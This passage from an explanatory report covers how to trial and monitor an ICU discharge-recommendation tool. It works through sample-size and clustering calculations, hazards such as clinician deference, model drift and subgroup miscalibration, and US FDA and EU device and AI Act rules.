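The analysis should include everyone admitted, since a policy judged only on discharged patients could look safe by keeping risky patients in the unit until they died. The main outcomes would be death within 90 days of admission, unplanned readmission or death within seven days of discharge, and total days in intensive care, including second stays. Researchers should also count patients who waited for a bed or were refused one, because they stand to gain most from earlier discharges.

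Suppose the trial aims to detect a fall in unsuccessful discharges from 7% to 5%. The 7% is realistic for a seven-day period, since Heo and colleagues found about that rate at a Korean hospital as well as in Boston. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of discharges needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

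With $p_1=0.07$ and $p_2=0.05$, this gives about 2,210. But patients in the same unit share doctors and wards, so their outcomes are correlated. For this design, the trial has to multiply the number by

$$1+(m-1)\rho-m\eta$$

where $m$ is the number of discharges per unit in each period, $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same unit and period, and $\eta$ is the correlation between different periods in the same unit. Assume $m=100$, $\rho=0.01$ and $\eta=0.005$. The factor is then 1.49, which raises the total for both groups to about 6,600 discharges.

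Fourteen units with six periods each would provide 8,400 discharges in a year, enough to allow for some missing data. If each unit stayed in one group all year, the factor would be 4.49 and the trial would need about 34 units. The two correlations are assumptions that a pilot study should replace with estimates.

A two-point fall in the failure rate may be unrealistic. If the advice changes the decision for only 15% of patients, the failure rate among them would have to fall by about 13 points. A more realistic aim is to shorten stays without raising the failure rate by two points or more. If the true failure rate is 7% in both groups, ruling out such a rise takes about 2,560 discharges per group, or 3,800 after correcting for clustering. The same 14 units could provide that many discharges.

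They could not determine the effect on deaths, because detecting a fall in 90-day mortality from 20% to 18% would take about 6,000 patients per group even before the correction. The independent committee would still have to monitor deaths throughout the trial.

If a trial alternates periods with the software on and off, doctors may learn from the advice and keep following it during the "off" periods. Results in the two groups would then be similar even if the advice was harmful, and researchers could wrongly conclude that it was safe. They could leave a gap between periods and check whether decisions in the "off" periods gradually become more like the policy's. If they do, it would be safer to keep each unit in one group throughout the trial.

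### Hazards that appear only in use

A successful discharge policy can make its own simulator out of date. If the unit sends patients to the ward sooner, ward nurses will look after sicker patients than those in the training records. Retraining on new records can add to the error. If doctors keep patients in intensive care because the tool identifies them as high-risk, and most recover, a new model may learn that such patients are at low risk. The hospital should store every recommendation alongside the doctor's decision, and repeat the earlier tests before it installs a retrained version.

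A hospital that uses the tool should also continuously compare predicted and actual discharge failures, although a single unit will learn slowly. A unit with 60 discharges a month and a failure rate of 7% expects about four failures a month, but by chance alone it would see eight or more about once every 18 months. Hospitals that use the same tool should therefore pool their figures.

Doctors may also stop questioning the advice. In the trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors adopted 752 of 760 insulin recommendations. The advice may have been good, but we can't rule out deference from that number alone. Deference is especially dangerous for discharge because the doctor may be the only safeguard against confounding. If Anna's weak cough is missing from the data, only someone at her bedside can take it into account. Doctors should record their own decision before they see the policy's recommendation,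 and supervisors should review cases in which they changed their minds.

Pressure to free beds can lead hospital staff to change the policy. Intensive care units internationally report that they are routinely about 90% full, and they manage competing demand through discharge decisions, according to *Predicting Early Unplanned Readmission to Critical Care Units Using Machine Learning*. In Anna's first example, doubling the penalty for each half-day in the unit was enough for the policy to send her to the ward. A manager could make that change in a settings menu during a busy week. The hospital should lock the penalty at the value used in the trial, and require clinical approval and new tests before using any other value.

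Average accuracy can hide large errors for particular groups. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, tested versions of Pacmed's model on patients at three Dutch hospitals. These are the results for Amsterdam, before any recalibration:

| Amsterdam patients | Actual failures within 7 days | Predicted by Amsterdam's model | Predicted by a model from the other two hospitals |
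|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Heart surgery | 2.2% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Others | 9.2% | 8.1% | 9.3% |

Amsterdam's own model was almost exactly right on average, but it overestimated the risk after heart surgery and underestimated it for everyone else. A discharge policy based on it could keep heart surgery patients in intensive care too long and send other patients to the ward too soon. The outside model was accurate for the other patients but put the risk after heart surgery at three times its true level. Hospitals should check calibration separately by type of admission, age, sex and ethnicity, and switch the advice off for any group with large errors or too few patients to judge.

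Moving a simulator to another hospital changes the wards as well as the patients. The neural network built by Heo and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.80 in Boston and 0.76 in Korea. McWilliams and colleagues found that 12.6% of patients in their American cohort died in hospital after leaving the ICU or returned to it, compared with 5.8% in Bristol. Differences in patients probably explain much of this gap, but ward care may contribute. A simulator trained at a hospital where one ward nurse looks after six patients at night will underestimate the danger of discharge where one nurse looks after 20. The new hospital should refit the post-discharge model to its own outcomes, include ward staffing if possible, and start again at the first stage.

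### US and EU rules

In the United States, software that supports medical decisions is a medical device unless it meets four conditions in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, and its purpose must be to support or advise a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

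A learned simulator would probably fail the last condition, because no doctor can check how a neural network produced a thousand rollouts. A compact state model with a readable table is more likely to meet it. Either model could fail the first condition if it used continuous data from bedside monitors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the conditions in the law remain.

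If the software is a device, its maker normally needs FDA authorisation to sell it. A trial that poses a significant risk to patients needs FDA approval before it starts. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the maker agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for future updates, which could cover regular retraining.

In the European Union, Regulation 2017/745 on medical devices puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body, which is an independent organisation, must assess software in any of these classes before it can carry a CE mark, which allows it to be sold. The mark does not require a randomised trial. Pacmed Critical already had the CE mark when its on/off study was under way.

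The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs this outside assessment. Makers of high-risk AI will have to manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep logs and design the system for human oversight, including measures against over-reliance. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 August 2028 for medical devices and from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as the triage of emergency patients. The medical-device regulation already applies.
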